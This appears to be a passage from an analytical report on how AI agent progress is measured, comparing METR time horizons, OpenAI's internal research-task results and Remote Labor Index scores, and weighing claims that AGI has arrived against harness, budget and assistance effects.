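Developers train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade, which helps explain why agents do best on those tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that fields without automatic grading may not have seen the same acceleration.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last.

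Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing benchmark-style horizons at 80% success with results OpenAI and Google report from work inside their companies. For the same models, the benchmark-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September, he estimated a benchmark-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

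Naam's largest ratio is probably much too high. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch's index, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. When METR measured public models in November, they reached about that length at 50% success, a far easier standard. The estimate of a little over two hours at 80% would make the gap about 11 times. The gap appears similar at 50%, since OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

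A tenfold gap is still large, but part of it may exist because some jobs inside a company are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work. METR's tasks, by contrast, are ones that people can complete, or that METR believes they could.

### From assisted work to unassisted work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is narrower than the phrase suggests, since a junior colleague might take on a whole project and return with results. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

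According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which draws on the same data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, fewer than 30 of those successes would have been unassisted.

Human intervention in an agent's work may be trivial, such as granting access to a folder, or it may supply the idea that makes the project work. Needing help doesn't show a lack of intelligence, since employees need it too, but they can usually tell when they need it and whom to ask. An agent that requests a missing password shows the same ability, while one that continues in the wrong direction until a researcher happens to notice does not, even though both runs may be counted as successes.

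The difference matters a great deal under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but less under the ten-ability test, which measures what a system can do in short exercises.

### From several systems to one

The AGI Society's warning about Astra and the stronger model that found the Navier–Stokes proof also applies when people say that "AI" can prove theorems, write software and design a chart. Each statement is true of some system, but not necessarily of the same one. In September, Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, so a list of the best scores in each field combined results from different models.

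Someone could combine the two models by giving an orchestrator access to both, but the combined system would need its own test. An orchestrator that sends too many problems to the wrong model could do worse than the better model alone, as GPT-5 did when Su and colleagues gave it other models to call.

### Between the model and the system

In a headline about the Remote Labor Index, 新智元 said that Fable 5 was two and a half times as good as GPT-5.5 at earning money by itself. The scores were 16.1% and 6.3%, so the ratio is correct. But Fable had a budget three times as large, and both models ran in a harness that included a critic, so the scores compare whole systems of model, software and budget. The model surely accounts for some of the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

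The opposite mistake is to assume that a product can do whatever its model can. Most of the narrow products that Pan and colleagues studied ran on general models. A buyer who reads that a model has solved famous mathematical problems learns almost nothing about how a refund agent built on it will handle an unusual complaint. For example, the agent may not have permission to open the file that explains the complaint.

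### From a failure to an inability

Critics are also wrong to treat one failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one harness and 41.2% on the public games in another harness, which had a searchable log. The first score was accurate for the agent tested, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that GPT-5.5 can't learn unfamiliar games.

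Some defenders of the AGI claim go further and say that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right harness. Todd, writing before Astra's release, replied that some of the weaknesses he saw looked like gaps in the models' own skills, such as poor visual navigation and trouble judging how confident to be. He also argued that if the right harness is hard to build and nobody has built it, AGI isn't here yet, whatever the models might do in a better one.

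His second reply is convincing against a claim about present agents, because someone who says that AGI has arrived has to point to a system that exists. The reply is weaker against a claim about the model's potential, because the right harness may be only a few lines of code. Changing two settings, for example, almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Critics should therefore try several good harnesses before they blame a failure on the model, and anyone who says the model could do better should produce the harness that shows it.

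### How quickly the failures are shrinking

Optimists can fairly reply to any list of things agents can't do that such lists go out of date. In early 2026 Todd wrote that AI was worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He wrote that it also struggled with people trying to cheat it, and that children still played Pokémon better. The models he described are several generations behind those now on sale.

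| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Machine-learning engineering (MLE-bench) | 17% (2024) | About 65% (early 2026) |
| Cybersecurity problems (Cybench) | 15% (2024) | 93% (early 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 1 hour (March 2025) | 27 hours, on harder tasks (November 2026) |

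VentureBeat reported the figures for MLE-bench and Cybench. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that METR's horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

AI development may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

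Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge the pace of progress. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though the new tasks are harder and the old ones might have given a higher number.

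The same trend can look steep or gentle depending on whether people count successes or failures. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. The success rate matters to a client who can try an agent cheaply and discard bad work, but a firm that wants to stop checking the agent's work has more reason to look at the failure rate.

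An optimist could also use the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which rose 27-fold, from about 0.026 to 0.70. Another 27-fold rise over the next 13 months would bring the success rate to about 95%. This calculation isn't a forecast, and part of the earlier rise came from better harnesses, which can't provide the same improvement twice. But it shows why a score of 41.3% is weak evidence that freelance work will stay beyond agents' abilities for long.

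Progress outside the benchmarks has been slower in at least one case. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much less between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data predict. The comparison covers only a few months at one company, and researchers may have given agents harder work over that period.

The trends make it reasonable to expect that agents will do much more remote work, with much less help, within a year or two. But Huang and Brockman said that AGI was already here, and expected improvements don't change what present agents still get wrong.
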